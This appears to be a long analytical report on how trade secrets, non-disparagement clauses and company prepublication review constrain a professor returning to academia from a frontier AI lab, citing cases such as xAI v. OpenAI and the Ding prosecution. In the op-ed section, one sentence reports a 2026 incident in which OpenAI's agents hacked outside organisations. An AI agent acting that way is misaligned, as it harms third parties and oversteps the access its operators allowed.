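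The lab's claim is weakest when the professor describes an internal debate about risk. The record of a meeting may well contain secrets, such as a launch date or the cost of a safeguard, and xAI's list includes product roadmaps and research plans. But if the professor leaves those out and says only that two managers objected and a third overruled them, a competitor could probably do little with the information except embarrass the lab. In Religious Technology Center v. Wollersheim (1986), the Ninth Circuit refused to treat Scientology's scriptures as trade secrets when the church argued that they had spiritual value but not that they gave it a commercial advantage. Embarrassment seems no closer to economic value than religious harm does, though a lab would say that a damaged reputation costs it sales.

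Labs also have to identify their secrets fairly precisely. The legal scholar John Villasenor, quoted by Beck Reed Riden, writes that a company cannot in effect claim that whatever its algorithm is doing is its trade secret. In a different kind of case, xAI asked a federal court to block a California law that requires AI developers to publish high-level summaries of their training data. The judge refused in March 2026, criticising the company's "generalizations and hypotheticals" (Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026)). *Trade Secrets 2026* (Nathan, Jameson and Hadzimehmodovic, 2026) discusses the ruling as a meeting point of AI and trade-secret law. By July the dispute had reached the Ninth Circuit, where California asked the judges to uphold the decision (Law360's *Calif. Tells 9th Circ. AI Disclosure Law Helps Consumers*). That suit was about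 whether a state may compel disclosure, so it only hints at how a judge would treat a lab that described its secret as "our safety work".

### Telling a student that a method failed

The professor's second plan is to warn a doctoral student that his chosen method failed at the lab. Her knowledge of the failure is negative know-how, which can be a trade secret. The official comment to the Uniform Trade Secrets Act, the model for most state laws, gives the example of long and expensive research proving that a process will not work. The federal definition covers all types of technical information with actual or potential value. It does not mention failures, but a competitor would plainly pay to avoid spending four months on a method that fails.

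The case against protecting knowledge of failures is that people cannot unlearn it. If the professor may not use what she knows, then strictly speaking she must repeat the lab's mistakes, or let her students repeat them, to obey the law. This looks absurd, and it conflicts with the rule that she keeps her general skill, since much of an expert's skill is knowing what tends not to work. Courts seem most willing to protect negative know-how when it is part of a larger body of research, and lawsuits about a failure alone are uncommon. The rule is therefore less settled than the official comment makes it look.

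Much depends on what she tells the student. "I would not bet a thesis on this" is a professional judgment that she might have formed from published work. If she says that her team at the lab spent four months on the method with a very large model and had no success, she discloses a fact about the lab's research. If she adds that it failed because the model learned to recognise the training examples, she discloses the most valuable part. Unfortunately, that explanation would also help the student most. A method can fail for reasons peculiar to one model or dataset, and without knowing why the lab's attempt failed, he cannot tell whether his own version would fail too.

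She has some safer ways to help. She can give him published papers that report problems with similar methods, if any exist. She can ask the lab for permission to tell him one sentence. Disclosure with the owner's consent is not misappropriation, and a lab that has abandoned the method may not care. She can also require a three-week pilot experiment before he commits a year to the project. If she required this only of him, the lab could object that she was using its secret, so it is better to require a pilot from every student in her group.

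If the professor gives no warning and the student discovers the failure himself, he may publish it. Independent derivation is a lawful way to learn a trade secret, and once his result is in print, the lab has no secret left to protect. Her silence is therefore legally the safest course for both of them, but the student loses a year. Because the lab also loses its secret, it might have done better to let her speak to him in confidence.

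But a hint from the professor could undermine a student's claim to have worked independently, and suspicious timing would weaken that claim further. In the self-driving car case WeRide v. Kun Huang (2019), a company founded by WeRide's former chief executive showed advanced driving abilities ten weeks after another former employee's last day at WeRide. An expert said nobody could have developed them independently so quickly, and the judge relied on this in granting a preliminary injunction, according to Beck Reed Riden. If the professor's students reproduce a lab safeguard in their first term after her return, the lab can make the same argument.

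### Students, co-authors and the university

The student can be liable even though he has no contract with the lab. Under the United States Code, a person misappropriates a trade secret if he discloses or uses it when he knows, or has reason to know, that it came from someone who owed the owner a duty of secrecy. The student knows that his supervisor spent the last two years at the lab. If she introduces a result with "don't repeat this, but at the lab we found", he has every reason to know that she owes the lab secrecy, and he takes a risk if he builds a chapter on the result. He has a better defence if she only suggests an experiment and he has no idea that the suggestion comes from the lab's work.

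A letter from the lab's lawyers could end that defence, because from then on he would have reason to know. Under a separate rule in the statute, people who learn a secret by accident or mistake become liable for using or disclosing it if they find out that it is a secret before they have materially changed their position. A student who had already spent a year on the work could argue that the letter came too late. Whether his university would accept the disputed thesis would depend on its own rules.

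A co-author in another country who sees only a plausible plan for an experiment probably has no reason to suspect that it contains a trade secret, but the lab could still ask a court to stop the whole paper. In DVD Copy Control Association v. Bunner (2003), the California Supreme Court held that a court order against publishing trade secrets online does not necessarily violate the First Amendment. The court emphasised that the secret in that case, technical information about DVD encryption, was not a matter of public concern. There would be a much stronger case that a paper about a dangerous flaw in a widely used model is a matter of public concern.

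Universities may also be liable for what their employees do at work. In xAI's suit against OpenAI, Judge Rita Lin rejected the argument that OpenAI was responsible for the engineer Xuechen Li as his employer, because he had never started work there. A university could not use that defence if a professor disclosed a trade secret in a seminar, because teaching is part of her job. Public universities are better protected than private ones. Federal trade-secret law exempts otherwise lawful activity by state bodies, probably including universities such as Berkeley, and states are generally immune from damages suits in federal court. Stanford has no such immunity, and the professor could be personally liable at either university.

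### Lawsuits over AI secrets

AI companies are increasingly suing competitors and former employees over trade secrets, lawyers told Law360 (*In AI Race, Trade Secret Suits Become Popular Safeguard*). One reason is that the law offers few other protections for AI technology. Two lawsuits by xAI and one prosecution involving Google show how these cases have gone so far.

xAI accused Li of breach of contract, trade-secret misappropriation, fraud and a violation of California's computer-access law. The alleged theft included its entire source code. After Lin's temporary order against him in September 2025, OpenAI withdrew its job offer. The order allowed for the possibility that Li would refuse to hand over material because it might incriminate him, and the US District Court for the Northern District of California asked both sides for written arguments on the point. No final ruling on xAI's claims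 against him seems to have been reported.

xAI filed its suit against OpenAI the same month. It alleged that eight employees had left for OpenAI in quick succession, that Li and another engineer, Jimmy Fraiture, had copied code and other confidential material, and that a finance executive had taken data-centre plans. Several had communicated with the same OpenAI recruiter over the encrypted app Signal. Lin dismissed the complaint in February 2026, writing that xAI "does not point to any misconduct by OpenAI" (Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Beats X.AI Trade Secrets Lawsuit Over Ex-Staff, Code* (2026)). She added that xAI might have claims against "a couple of its former employees", as Heise's *No plausible claim* reported. By this reasoning, a university that merely rehires a professor who knows secrets has done nothing wrong, but the professor gets no such comfort.

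In June, Lin dismissed the amended complaint and ruled that xAI could not try again. Part of the complaint concerned a presentation that Li gave while OpenAI was recruiting him. xAI failed to show that he had disclosed any trade secrets in it, or that OpenAI had induced him to steal any, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI wins dismissal of trade secret lawsuit by Elon Musk’s xAI* (2026). This is encouraging for academics, who often give talks about past work, because a company has to do more than assume that a talk contained its secrets. News outlets do not appear to have reported an appeal.

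The criminal case against Linwei Ding is more serious. He joined Google as a software engineer in 2019 and began copying files three years later, while a Chinese start-up was trying to recruit him. The files described the hardware and software that Google uses to train large AI models. At trial his lawyer argued that the documents did not meet the legal definition of trade secrets and that prosecutors were treating violations of Google's rules for employees as crimes (Bloomberg Law's *Google Engineer Disputes AI Secrets in China Espionage Trial* (2026)). Confidential documents are not always trade secrets, but in January 2026 the jury convicted him on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of trade-secret theft, over thousands of pages of material.

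On 20 August Judge Vince Chhabria threw out Ding's espionage convictions because prosecutors had not shown that Ding knew or intended that his conduct would benefit the Chinese government. Chhabria upheld the theft convictions, each of which carries up to ten years in prison (Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned*, 2026). On 1 September Ding received a prison sentence of one year minus a day, followed by two years of supervised release, with nearly $190,000 in restitution and a $2,500 fine (Miller, *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*, 2026). Business Today (2026) gives the fine as $25,000. Ding is appealing, and the US State Department has since sanctioned his business network (MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*).

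### No known suit against a returning professor

No AI lab appears to have sued a professor for what she taught or published after returning to her university. In the three cases above, the company or prosecutors accused people of copying files to take to a competitor or a new business. The professor kept no files and is going back to teach, so these cases are a poor guide to her legal risk.

A lack of lawsuits does not show that labs are indifferent to what professors say. Few professors have yet returned from long stays at frontier labs, and a lab that objects to a paper can block it in review or send a letter well before going to court. Disputes that go to private arbitration may never become public. Professors may also be cautious enough that disputes seldom arise. Labs also have good reasons not to sue. A lab would have to describe its secret to a court, and suing a well-liked academic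 would make it harder to recruit others.

Some kinds of disclosure are also hard to prove. Beck Reed Riden argue that it may be impossible to show from outside that a stolen file shaped a competitor's model, because even the people who build these models do not fully understand them. Advice that the professor gives a student in her office is at least as hard to trace. A paper, however, puts the disclosure in print under her name. If a lab ever brings such a case, it will more likely be about a publication than a conversation, even though the conversation may have revealed more.

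The professor's best protection is a written release that lists what she may use after she leaves the lab. *Duties of an Ex-employee*, a guide for engineers from the Climate Change and Public Health Law Site, recommends negotiating one at the start of the job, because the risk seems much more concrete to an employer once someone is about to leave. The release could list the evaluation methods she taught before her leave and the general techniques she expects to teach afterwards.

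## Non-disparagement clauses at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind

The professor's third plan is to write an op-ed arguing that the lab puts product launches ahead of safety. If all her evidence came from newspapers and the lab's own announcements, neither her NDA nor trade-secret law would stop her from publishing it, but a non-disparagement clause could.

A non-disparagement clause is meant to protect the company's reputation, so it applies even to public facts. It can also cover true statements, whereas truth is generally a defense against a defamation claim. Beth Barnes, a former OpenAI employee who became head of research at METR, wrote in a comment on the 2024 LessWrong post *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* that confidentiality agreements already rule out criticism based on what someone saw inside a lab. The non-disparagement clause therefore only matters, she wrote, for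 criticism based on public information.

Academics are supposed to offer that kind of criticism. Journalists, legislators and students ask a computer science professor for her views, while an engineer who moves to another company may never want to comment on her old employer.

### OpenAI's exit agreements

In mid-May 2024 Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, two leaders of OpenAI's safety work, resigned. People speculated about the reasons because former employees were saying almost nothing. On 17 May Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that OpenAI's exit agreement explained this silence. It forbade departing staff to criticise the company for the rest of their lives, or even to acknowledge that the agreement existed. Anyone who declined to sign, or who signed and then broke the agreement, could lose all their vested equity, which was probably worth millions of dollars (Piper, quoted in Willison, 2024).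 *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees*, a blog post, also quotes Piper's report at length.

The clause prohibited disparaging or derogatory statements made to any third party "in a manner reasonably calculated to harm OpenAI's reputation". Another term made a former employee who broke the promise liable for all damages OpenAI might incur, with no upper limit. *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* reproduces both passages and reports that the company had used such agreements since at least 2017, though the threat to equity came later.

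The ban on mentioning the agreement also did harm. People who know that a former employee has promised not to criticise a company can discount her praise and read little into her silence. Former OpenAI employees who signed the agreement could not disclose it, so their silence looked like contentment.

Most of the pressure to sign came from the equity. Vested shares usually belong to the employee outright, but OpenAI paid its staff in units, and its documents allowed it to cancel them or block their sale. Because the company was private, employees could turn units into cash only at occasional sales that it organised. Barnes recalled that she would have sold hers sooner if she could, and that OpenAI did not let her donate them or give them to a colleague. Anyone the company excluded from these sales would still have held units worth a lot on paper, but could not have cashed them in.

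Piper published a second story on 22 May, based on hundreds of pages of leaked documents. In two cases that Vox reviewed, the exit papers expired after seven days, leaving little time to find a lawyer and decide whether to risk millions of dollars. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, and Diane Yoon, the head of personnel, had signed a letter that required departing staff to sign a release within 60 days if they wanted to keep their vested units. Vox also reported that when one departing employee resisted, OpenAI warned that refusing to sign could mean exclusion from future sales of units.

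Daniel Kokotajlo, who had worked on AI governance at OpenAI, refused to sign the non-disparagement agreement. He wrote that the equity he expected to give up was about 85% of his family's net worth. In *OpenAI fallout*, a LessWrong discussion, one reader blamed greed for almost everyone else signing. Another thought this unfair, because few people would give up millions of dollars to be more critical on Twitter when hardly anyone would care what they wrote, but conceded that safety researchers were in a somewhat different position. A tenured professor's position is also different, because she has a secure salary to go back to and her opinion carries some weight. But the equity from two years at a lab could still be worth more than she would earn in decades of teaching.

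### Altman's reply and the signatures

Sam Altman replied publicly on 18 May that OpenAI had never clawed back anyone's vested equity and would not do so if people refused to sign. He accepted that the exit papers had contained a provision for cancelling equity, apologised for it and said he "did not know this was happening". OpenAI had given Piper a similar assurance. When she asked whether it was a change of policy, a spokesperson answered that the statement "reflects reality", according to *Articles about recent OpenAI departures*, a forum discussion. Several former employees told Piper it would be a big change.

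The second Vox story made Altman's ignorance harder to believe. As Gizmodo pointed out, he and other senior executives had signed documents that put former employees' equity at risk. Altman signed the incorporation papers, dated April 2023, of the company that held the equity. Those papers gave OpenAI broad power to take units back or block their sale. He may have signed them without studying every passage, but few documents that a chief executive signs give the company such control over most of its employees' savings.

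Sam Altman's claim that OpenAI never took anyone's equity may well be true, and no former employee seems to have come forward with a counterexample. But this is less reassuring than it appears, because OpenAI would have had no need to take equity if the threat of losing it made nearly everyone comply.

### The release of 23 May 2024

At first, the only remedy OpenAI offered former employees was to contact Altman privately, as the blogger thezvi complained in *OpenAI*. On 23 May the company announced that it was removing non-disparagement clauses from its standard exit papers and releasing former employees from the ones they had signed, "unless the nondisparagement provision was mutual".

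OpenAI's general release did not cover mutual agreements, in which the company also promises not to criticise the person who is leaving. Piper, commenting on *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, said that this exception applied to Sutskever and probably to Anthropic's leaders, several of whom had left OpenAI to found their company. If she is right, the heads of one frontier lab remained legally bound not to criticise another, though their opinions of it would be unusually well informed. For a professor negotiating her exit, a mutual clause would protect her own reputation, but at OpenAI it would also have excluded her from the general release.

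OpenAI told some former employees by e-mail that the company "does not intend to enforce the Agreement". Its e-mails to others released them only from the non-disparagement clause and from a promise not to recruit OpenAI's staff. On a literal reading, this second group still had to keep the agreement itself secret. One of them, who had worked at OpenAI in 2017, wanted to announce the release but realised that doing so would reveal the original promise. This person asked the personnel department for permission and got it before saying anything in public.

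Barnes was unsure of the legal status of the informal e-mail OpenAI had sent her, because her agreement could be changed only in writing signed by both parties. These e-mails also did not change the duty of confidentiality that staff had accepted when they were hired. A former employee could now call OpenAI reckless, but could not support the charge with anything she had seen there unless it was already public.

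### Who was bound and who was free

*Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* appeared about a week later and tried to establish who was still bound. It estimated that more than 500 people might have signed, of whom only five had publicly reported being released. Its name comes from the warrant canary, a notice on a company's website that it has never received a secret government order for its customers' data. If the notice disappears, readers can guess that the company has received one. The post asked former employees who were free to criticise OpenAI to say so, which would make the others' silence more noticeable.

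The post focused particularly on people who had gone on to test AI models or advise governments. The list changed as some of them replied.

| Person | Post in mid-2024 | What the person had said publicly |
|---|---|---|
| Paul Christiano | Head of safety, US AI Safety Institute | Nothing |
| Jade Leung | Chief technology officer, UK AI Safety Institute | Nothing |
| Bilva Chandra | Senior AI policy adviser, US National Institute of Standards and Technology | Nothing |
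| Charlotte Stix | Head of governance, Apollo Research | Nothing |
| Jack Clark | Co-founder, Anthropic | Nothing |
| Beth Barnes | Head of research, METR | Signed, since released |
| Geoffrey Irving | Research director, UK AI Safety Institute | Never signed |
| Chris Painter | Head of policy, METR | Never signed |
| Remco Zwetsloot | Executive director, Horizon Institute for Public Service | Never signed |

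The first five may never have signed, or may have signed and been released by then. Piper thought the release was broad. About half a dozen people she had spoken to beforehand all later told her that OpenAI had released them, and they had nothing in common that would explain special treatment. Some people who signed before 2019 did not get an email, but those she knew of were released when they asked. She guessed that anyone on the list of silent officials who had been bound had been freed, though by her own account Clark may have been an exception. Her evidence for a broad release is good, but she has less evidence about any particular person.

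Jacob Hilton, a former OpenAI researcher who had been under one of the agreements, doubted that the clause had much effect on people in these roles. He argued that officials and evaluators usually avoid criticising particular companies anyway, because they want to look impartial. Another reader replied that this makes a hidden promise worse, because on the rare occasion when such a person feels obliged to speak, the public needs to know that she has a personal reason not to. Hilton agreed that his first comment had been too strong, but he still thought that the post misdescribed the agreement when it claimed that signatories could do nothing to make OpenAI less valuable.

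A professor who joins a government panel after her leave is in a similar position to these officials. Her colleagues on the panel would want to know if she had promised never to criticize a company under discussion, but under OpenAI's old terms she could not have told them.

### Anthropic's severance agreements

At the end of June 2024, Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, wrote on the forum that Anthropic had also asked some employees to sign non-disparagement agreements and keep quiet about them. Anthropic's Sam McCandlish replied there in early July. He said that Anthropic had included non-disparagement terms by default in severance agreements and in some employment contracts outside the United States, but had never tied them to vested equity. He added that the company had decided even this routine use conflicted with its mission, and had been removing the terms from its standard agreements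 since 1 June.

McCandlish also said that anyone who had signed such an agreement was free to say so, and he regretted that some agreements had been "unclear on this point". Neel Nanda, a former Anthropic researcher, replied that his agreement had explicitly forbidden him to discuss its existence or terms. Anthropic had since released him from it.

Anthropic's clauses put less pressure on people than OpenAI's did. An employee who refused to sign would presumably have lost a severance payment, but not money she had already earned. Companies normally pay severance to people they let go, so a professor who left on schedule to resume teaching might never have seen such an agreement. McCandlish promised only that Anthropic would not enforce old clauses against people who wanted to raise concerns about safety at the company. Someone who wanted to criticise its lobbying or its treatment of staff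 would have had to argue that the criticism was also a safety concern, or ask for a full release.

### The lifetime clause at Google DeepMind

OpenAI presented its non-disparagement clause to people when they were leaving, while many employees at Google DeepMind in London had accepted one as a condition of being hired. If the clause is in the hiring contract, a professor negotiating a leave could read it before she had anything to lose, but she could easily overlook a sentence about criticism in a long contract for a job she was pleased to get.

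The clause became a public issue because of Sofia Liguori, a research engineer who joined DeepMind in 2023 and worked on using AI to route electricity more efficiently. She objected to Google's military work, especially a classified AI agreement with the Pentagon and Project Nimbus, a $1.2 billion contract under which Google and Amazon supply cloud computing to Israel. *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* (Biddle, 2026) reports that she stopped work the day after the Pentagon deal was announced in April 2026, using sick leave and holiday. She formally resigned on 20 October.

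That week Liguori criticised Google in a BBC interview, although she understood her contract to forbid it for life. Slashdot's *Google Staff Resign In Backlash Over Its AI Contracts With Military* (2026) reproduces much of the BBC's report. She said she thought it was important for people to know these things, and that "talking about facts is not criticizing". A lawyer would probably advise against relying on that distinction, because a non-disparagement clause typically makes no exception for true statements, which can damage a reputation as much as false ones. Liguori also went beyond facts when she described her job to Breese (2026) as "building the nice face of the devil", in *The Google Whistleblower Taking on Big Tech Over Its Role in Gaza*.

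Her case shows what these clauses add to an NDA. She worked in a different part of the company and told Breese that she knew "nothing" about Nimbus when she joined. Much of what she later said about it had already been in the press. For instance, in Ette Media's *'Public still unaware of Google's complicity'* (2026), she said that an outside consultancy had advised Google not to provide AI tools under the contract. The Intercept had reported on that advice in 2025. An NDA would be of little use against someone repeating a news story. The non-disparagement clause applied to her because she was a former employee criticizing Google.

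Andreas Kirsch, an AI researcher, had also resigned that month. He told the BBC that Google's oversight was not good enough to deploy AI safely in classified settings or to develop superintelligence safely in future. Employees who stayed told the BBC their contracts made them scared to speak about AI safety or military uses. Google replied that it had dedicated channels for staff to raise concerns and strict policies against retaliation. Those channels may help fix a problem inside the company, but they do not help someone who thinks the public should know about it.

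After the resignations, British colleagues checked their contracts and found the same lifelong restriction, according to IBTimes UK's *Google Researchers Protest Lifetime Gag They Say Could Silence Criticism* (2026). The Washington Post reported on the resulting protest on 3 November. Dozens of employees had joined an internal discussion of the clause, and some compared it to Orwell's *1984*, as Wilkins (2026) recounts in *Google Staffers Say They're Being Silenced From Telling the Public the Truth*. One employee told the Post that people often learned about harms from AI only because staff spoke out.

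Google told the Post that it did not plan to enforce the clause against people who had left, and that it had begun removing it from new contracts. It had not changed existing contracts, according to The A.V. Club's *NDA-bound Google researchers want freedom to publicly discuss AI risks*. A spokesperson said that the company had always encouraged "an open dialogue about safety and responsibility". An executive gave British staff the same assurance about leavers that week, Breese reports. IBTimes UK describes the change for new hires as an end to restrictions after employment, so Google may still expect them not to criticise it while they work there, as most employers do. A professor on leave should expect the same.

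*Why I left Google DeepMind*, an essay by another former employee, describes how a proposal sent to Demis Hassabis, the lab's chief executive, went to senior policy staff and then stalled until Google signed the Pentagon deal. The writer thought that Google had handed over its AI without restrictions against killer robots or mass surveillance. Because the essay describes what happened to a proposal inside the company, it also raises a question of confidentiality, which Liguori's criticism mostly avoids. Google's promise not to enforce its non-disparagement clause would not cover a breach of confidence.

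### The professor's op-ed

Suppose the professor drafting her op-ed used to work at OpenAI. She can use evidence that anyone could find. She can quote Leike's public statement when he resigned that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". She can compare the dates on which the company released models with the dates on which it published safety tests of them. She can also cite the incident that OpenAI disclosed in the summer of 2026, in which its agents hacked outside organisations.

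Publishing the article would almost certainly have breached the exit agreement that OpenAI used until May 2024. The article is derogatory and public, and a reader would expect it to harm the company's reputation. She might argue that she meant to improve safety and that any harm to OpenAI was incidental, but she would risk losing her equity. OpenAI has since changed its standard exit papers, so she can probably publish now unless she agreed to an individual non-disparagement clause.

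A professor who worked at Anthropic most likely has no non-disparagement clause. If an old severance agreement does contain one, McCandlish's promise would cover an article about neglected safety. A professor who joined DeepMind's London office before the change still has the clause in her contract and depends on Google's statement that it will not enforce the clause against leavers. She has not yet left if she is on garden leave or has kept a part-time post at the lab after returning to campus.

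Her NDA still affects how she writes the article. The newspaper will want to identify her as the lab's former head of dangerous-capability evaluations, which is public and harmless. It will also want a sentence beginning "When I was there", but she should resist, because a claim like "I saw launches come first" summarises internal decisions. She may also know something confidential that favours the lab, for example that it once delayed a model by six weeks so that her team could finish testing. She can't mention this, and leaving it out would make her article unfair. The honest solution is to soften her argument to one she would still make if readers knew everything she knows.

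A professor who had signed a broad clause could avoid writing a critical op-ed, but she would find it harder to avoid criticizing the lab in everyday conversation. If a student with an offer from the lab asked whether to take it and she honestly said no, she would have made a disparaging statement to a third party. Under OpenAI's old agreement, she might also have broken a separate promise not to interfere with the company's relationship with "prospective employees". Hilton read that promise more narrowly, as a ban on stealing the company's business relationships. His reading seems more sensible, but the wording does not clearly exclude career advice.

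Her research could also cause trouble. Back at the university, she tests five publicly available models for dangerous abilities, using methods she developed before her leave, and her old lab's model does worst. One reader of *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* feared that being first author of such a study might count as disparagement. A court might well disagree, since a comparison is meant to inform people, not to harm whichever company comes last. But she would know about the risk while choosing which models to test and how to word the abstract, and readers couldn't tell whether it had influenced her.

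### Whether an unenforced clause does harm

These clauses arguably have little effect. No frontier lab is known to have sued a former employee for criticising it. Hilton thought that suing would have made OpenAI look extremely bad, and that some people who signed may not have noticed the clause. Barnes had legal advice that the whole agreement was probably unenforceable. She had assumed that it did not cover reasonable, factual criticism, and she did not recall fear of losing money ever affecting her decisions.

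A DeepMind employee gave the Post the opposing argument, which The A.V. Club quotes: "If it's not enforceable, then the reason is to basically intimidate people." Liguori's account offers some support. She told Breese that she had always been ready for Google to dismiss her for her activism, but that the risk of "being sued by Google is different". Google's parent company is worth around $3.5 trillion. Someone in her position, even if almost sure of winning, might not want to spend two years and her savings on a lawsuit.

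The employee's claim conflates what a clause does with what the company intended, which is hard to prove. Non-disparagement terms are common in severance agreements, and a lawyer may copy one from a template without thinking about AI safety. OpenAI's seven-day deadlines and its ban on mentioning the agreement are much better evidence that it intended to silence people than the clause alone. There is no comparable evidence about Google. However, Google has now said that it will not enforce the clause against former staff, and it is hard to see what legitimate use its lifelong part still has in existing contracts. Google could release everyone with a single signed notice instead of amending thousands of contracts.

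OpenAI's release in May 2024 was a rough test of the clause's effect. If the clause had been the main reason hundreds of people kept quiet, many of them should have started talking once it was gone. Some did, and a group of current and former lab employees published the "Right to Warn" letter less than two weeks later, but most said nothing. Hilton suggested that people wanted to avoid a controversy, were still deciding what to say, or worried that the company could retaliate in other ways, and that many just had no wish to disparage their former employer. Barnes put confidentiality agreements first among the forces that discourage criticism of labs, followed by the labs' informal power, such as their ability to collaborate less with a critic or make life harder for her colleagues, and researchers' own wish to remain neutral experts.

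So the clauses probably explain only a modest share of the silence. That share still matters, because it consists of informed opinion about public facts, and suppressing it protects no secrets. The clauses may also affect academics more than other former employees. Barnes thought that signing had influenced her somewhat, because she wanted a reputation for keeping her word so that labs would trust her with confidential information. A professor who studies frontier models needs the same trust. If she hopes for early access to the next model or a summer placement for a student, she will be reluctant to break a promise even when she is certain that nobody will sue.

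If a company announces that it will not enforce the clause, most of the legal danger goes away, but the clause stays in the contract. English courts can hold a company to such an assurance if someone has relied on it, though the company can often withdraw it for the future by giving reasonable notice. A professor would be fairly safe over an op-ed she published while Google's assurance was in force, but less safe over one she published five years later under different management. She should ask for a short letter, signed by someone with authority to change her contract, that names the clause and permanently releases her from it. The letter should also allow her to tell people about it.

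## Company review of papers and talks before publication

The professor's fourth plan is to finish a paper she began at the lab. Even if she criticises nobody, the lab could use prepublication review, in which an employer must clear such work first, to stop her from publishing it.

"Company review" can refer to three arrangements. Most commonly, a lab reviews what its current employees want to publish, and this power ends when they leave. A lab may also keep a claim over work that someone began there and wants to finish elsewhere. The strictest arrangement is a lifelong duty to submit everything one writes about a former employer for review, even if it contains no secrets.

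### The lifelong duty at the CIA

American intelligence officers accept a lifelong duty of this kind, and the leading case on it is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Snepp v. United States* (1980). Frank Snepp joined the CIA in 1968 and promised not to publish anything about the agency, during or after his employment, without its approval. He left in 1976 and then published *Decent Interval*, a book about the CIA in South Vietnam, without submitting it for review. The government conceded, for the purposes of the case, that the book contained no classified information, but the Court still ruled against Snepp. He had to hand over his profits from the book, for which he had already received about $60,000 in advances, and submit his future writing for review.

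The majority reasoned that a former agent who relies on his own judgment may reveal something that the CIA, which knows more, would have recognised as harmful. The agency's director had testified that some foreign sources stopped working with it because of books like Snepp's. Three justices dissented, arguing that Snepp had not harmed the interest his contract protected because he had revealed no secrets. They compared the contract to a private employee's non-compete agreement.

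In *Snepp*, the majority said that private competition law "simply has no bearing" on a contract the CIA makes under its statutory duty to protect intelligence sources. An AI company has no such duty, so the case would be a weak precedent for a lab that wanted the same power to review publications. In California, a professor could argue that a permanent veto over her papers would keep her from practising her profession. A free speech argument would be harder to make, because the First Amendment restrains governments, not companies. Even the CIA has to ask a court to block publication if it and an author cannot agree on what to remove.

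No frontier lab is known to require former employees to submit papers and talks for review indefinitely. The published terms from xAI and OpenAI forbid former employees to reveal confidential information without permission, but leave them to judge what is confidential. A professor therefore doesn't have to send her old lab a paper that uses only public information, even if it is about the lab's models. Labs keep most of their contracts private, though, so she would need to check her own to know whether it requires her to submit drafts.

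She could also submit a paper voluntarily. The U.S. Supreme Court noted that an agent who obtains clearance can publish "with no fear of liability", and a lab's written approval would give her similar comfort. But asking gives the lab a chance to object to things she was free to publish, and if it never replies, she will be less comfortable publishing than if she had not asked.

### Who reads a draft, and what they can do

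No lab appears to have published its full review procedure, but staff accounts describe it roughly. An employee normally shows a draft first to a manager or research lead, who can judge whether the work is sound and reveals anything valuable. Lawyers, communications staff and senior executives may also have a say. Miles Brundage left his job as OpenAI's head of policy research in 2024. He said the company had become so high-profile, and reviewed its output "from so many different angles", that he found it hard to publish on all the topics he cared about, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Accused of Self-Censoring Research That Paints AI in a Bad Light*.

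Company reviewers may look for errors, confidential facts, details that would help an attacker, or conclusions that would embarrass the company. They can approve the draft, ask for changes, delay it or refuse it. A lab employee who disagrees with the decision generally has nobody outside the company to appeal to, whereas a dispute over a CIA manuscript can go to court.

An employee who publishes without approval risks her job. OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) lists unauthorised disclosure of confidential information to third parties as misconduct, although it lets staff report concerns to outside authorities without telling the company first. In the autumn of 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers who it said had broken its rules on handling sensitive information (CBS News, *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information*). The three said that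 their dismissals could discourage staff from raising concerns and working with independent experts (IBTimes UK, *OpenAI Fires Three AI Safety Researchers*, 2026). The dispute would probably make an employee hesitate to show an uncleared draft to a colleague at a university, even though it was not about a rejected paper.

Talks are harder to review than papers because a lab can approve a professor's slides in advance but not her answers to questions. If someone asks whether a result also holds for the lab's next model, she has a few seconds to decide what she may say, and even a pause could reveal something. She would do better to announce at the start that she will take questions only about published results.

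### Google DeepMind's rules since 2025

Google DeepMind's review is the best documented. In April 2025 the Financial Times, citing seven current and former DeepMind scientists, reported that the company had made it harder to publish research (The Next Web, *DeepMind's new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO*, 2025). Researchers needed several approvals, and some papers had to wait six months (Investing.com, *Google's DeepMind slows research publications to maintain AI edge*, 2025). The wait applied to papers on generative AI that the company considered "strategic".

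A six-month embargo is a reasonable compromise for a new training technique, since DeepMind gets a head start and everyone else eventually gets the result. The delay does more harm if the paper is about a danger in a product already on sale, because a newer model may have replaced the product by the time the paper appears. The wait can also be longer than six months. If an embargo ends a week after an annual conference's deadline, the author has to wait another year or publish elsewhere.

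DeepMind refused to release some papers, including ones with sensitive information about its Gemini models and comparisons that made Gemini look bad, according to ITdaily's *Gemini Above All*. It also blocked work on weaknesses in OpenAI's models (Sherwood News' *Google's DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage*), reportedly because it did not want to seem "hostile".

When a paper reveals a flaw in a competitor's product, delaying publication is more defensible than blocking it. Security researchers usually tell the maker privately, allow time for repairs and then publish, which protects users. Blocking the paper for good would protect relations between the two companies, but it would help users only if someone also told OpenAI about the flaw.

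According to ITdaily, DeepMind replied that it still shared a lot of research, but acknowledged that its policy had changed. It also said it had to balance its commitment to research against strategic and competitive interests. The change followed its 2023 merger with Google Brain, Google's other main AI research group. DeepMind's reply and the number of scientists who spoke to the newspaper make it fairly certain that the company tightened its rules. The accounts of particular blocked papers are less certain, because they come from unnamed people, some of whom had left DeepMind. One scientist called a ban on publishing "a career killer", and some said they quit because of it.

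DeepMind has published some of its safety research, including a paper of about 100 pages on its approach to the safety of artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people. But a general plan is unlikely to embarrass the company. The reports suggest that the papers most at risk of being held back are those that find a Google model less capable or less safe than a competitor's. A team that tests models for dangerous abilities is quite likely to write such a paper.

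### Policy papers and studies that OpenAI stopped

At OpenAI, researchers who study policy and economics have complained most about review. Brundage said the publishing constraints had "become too much". Tom Cunningham, an economist, left in September 2025, frustrated by limits on what he could publish. eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research*, citing Wired, reports that his farewell message described a tension between doing serious research and acting as OpenAI's "de facto advocacy arm".

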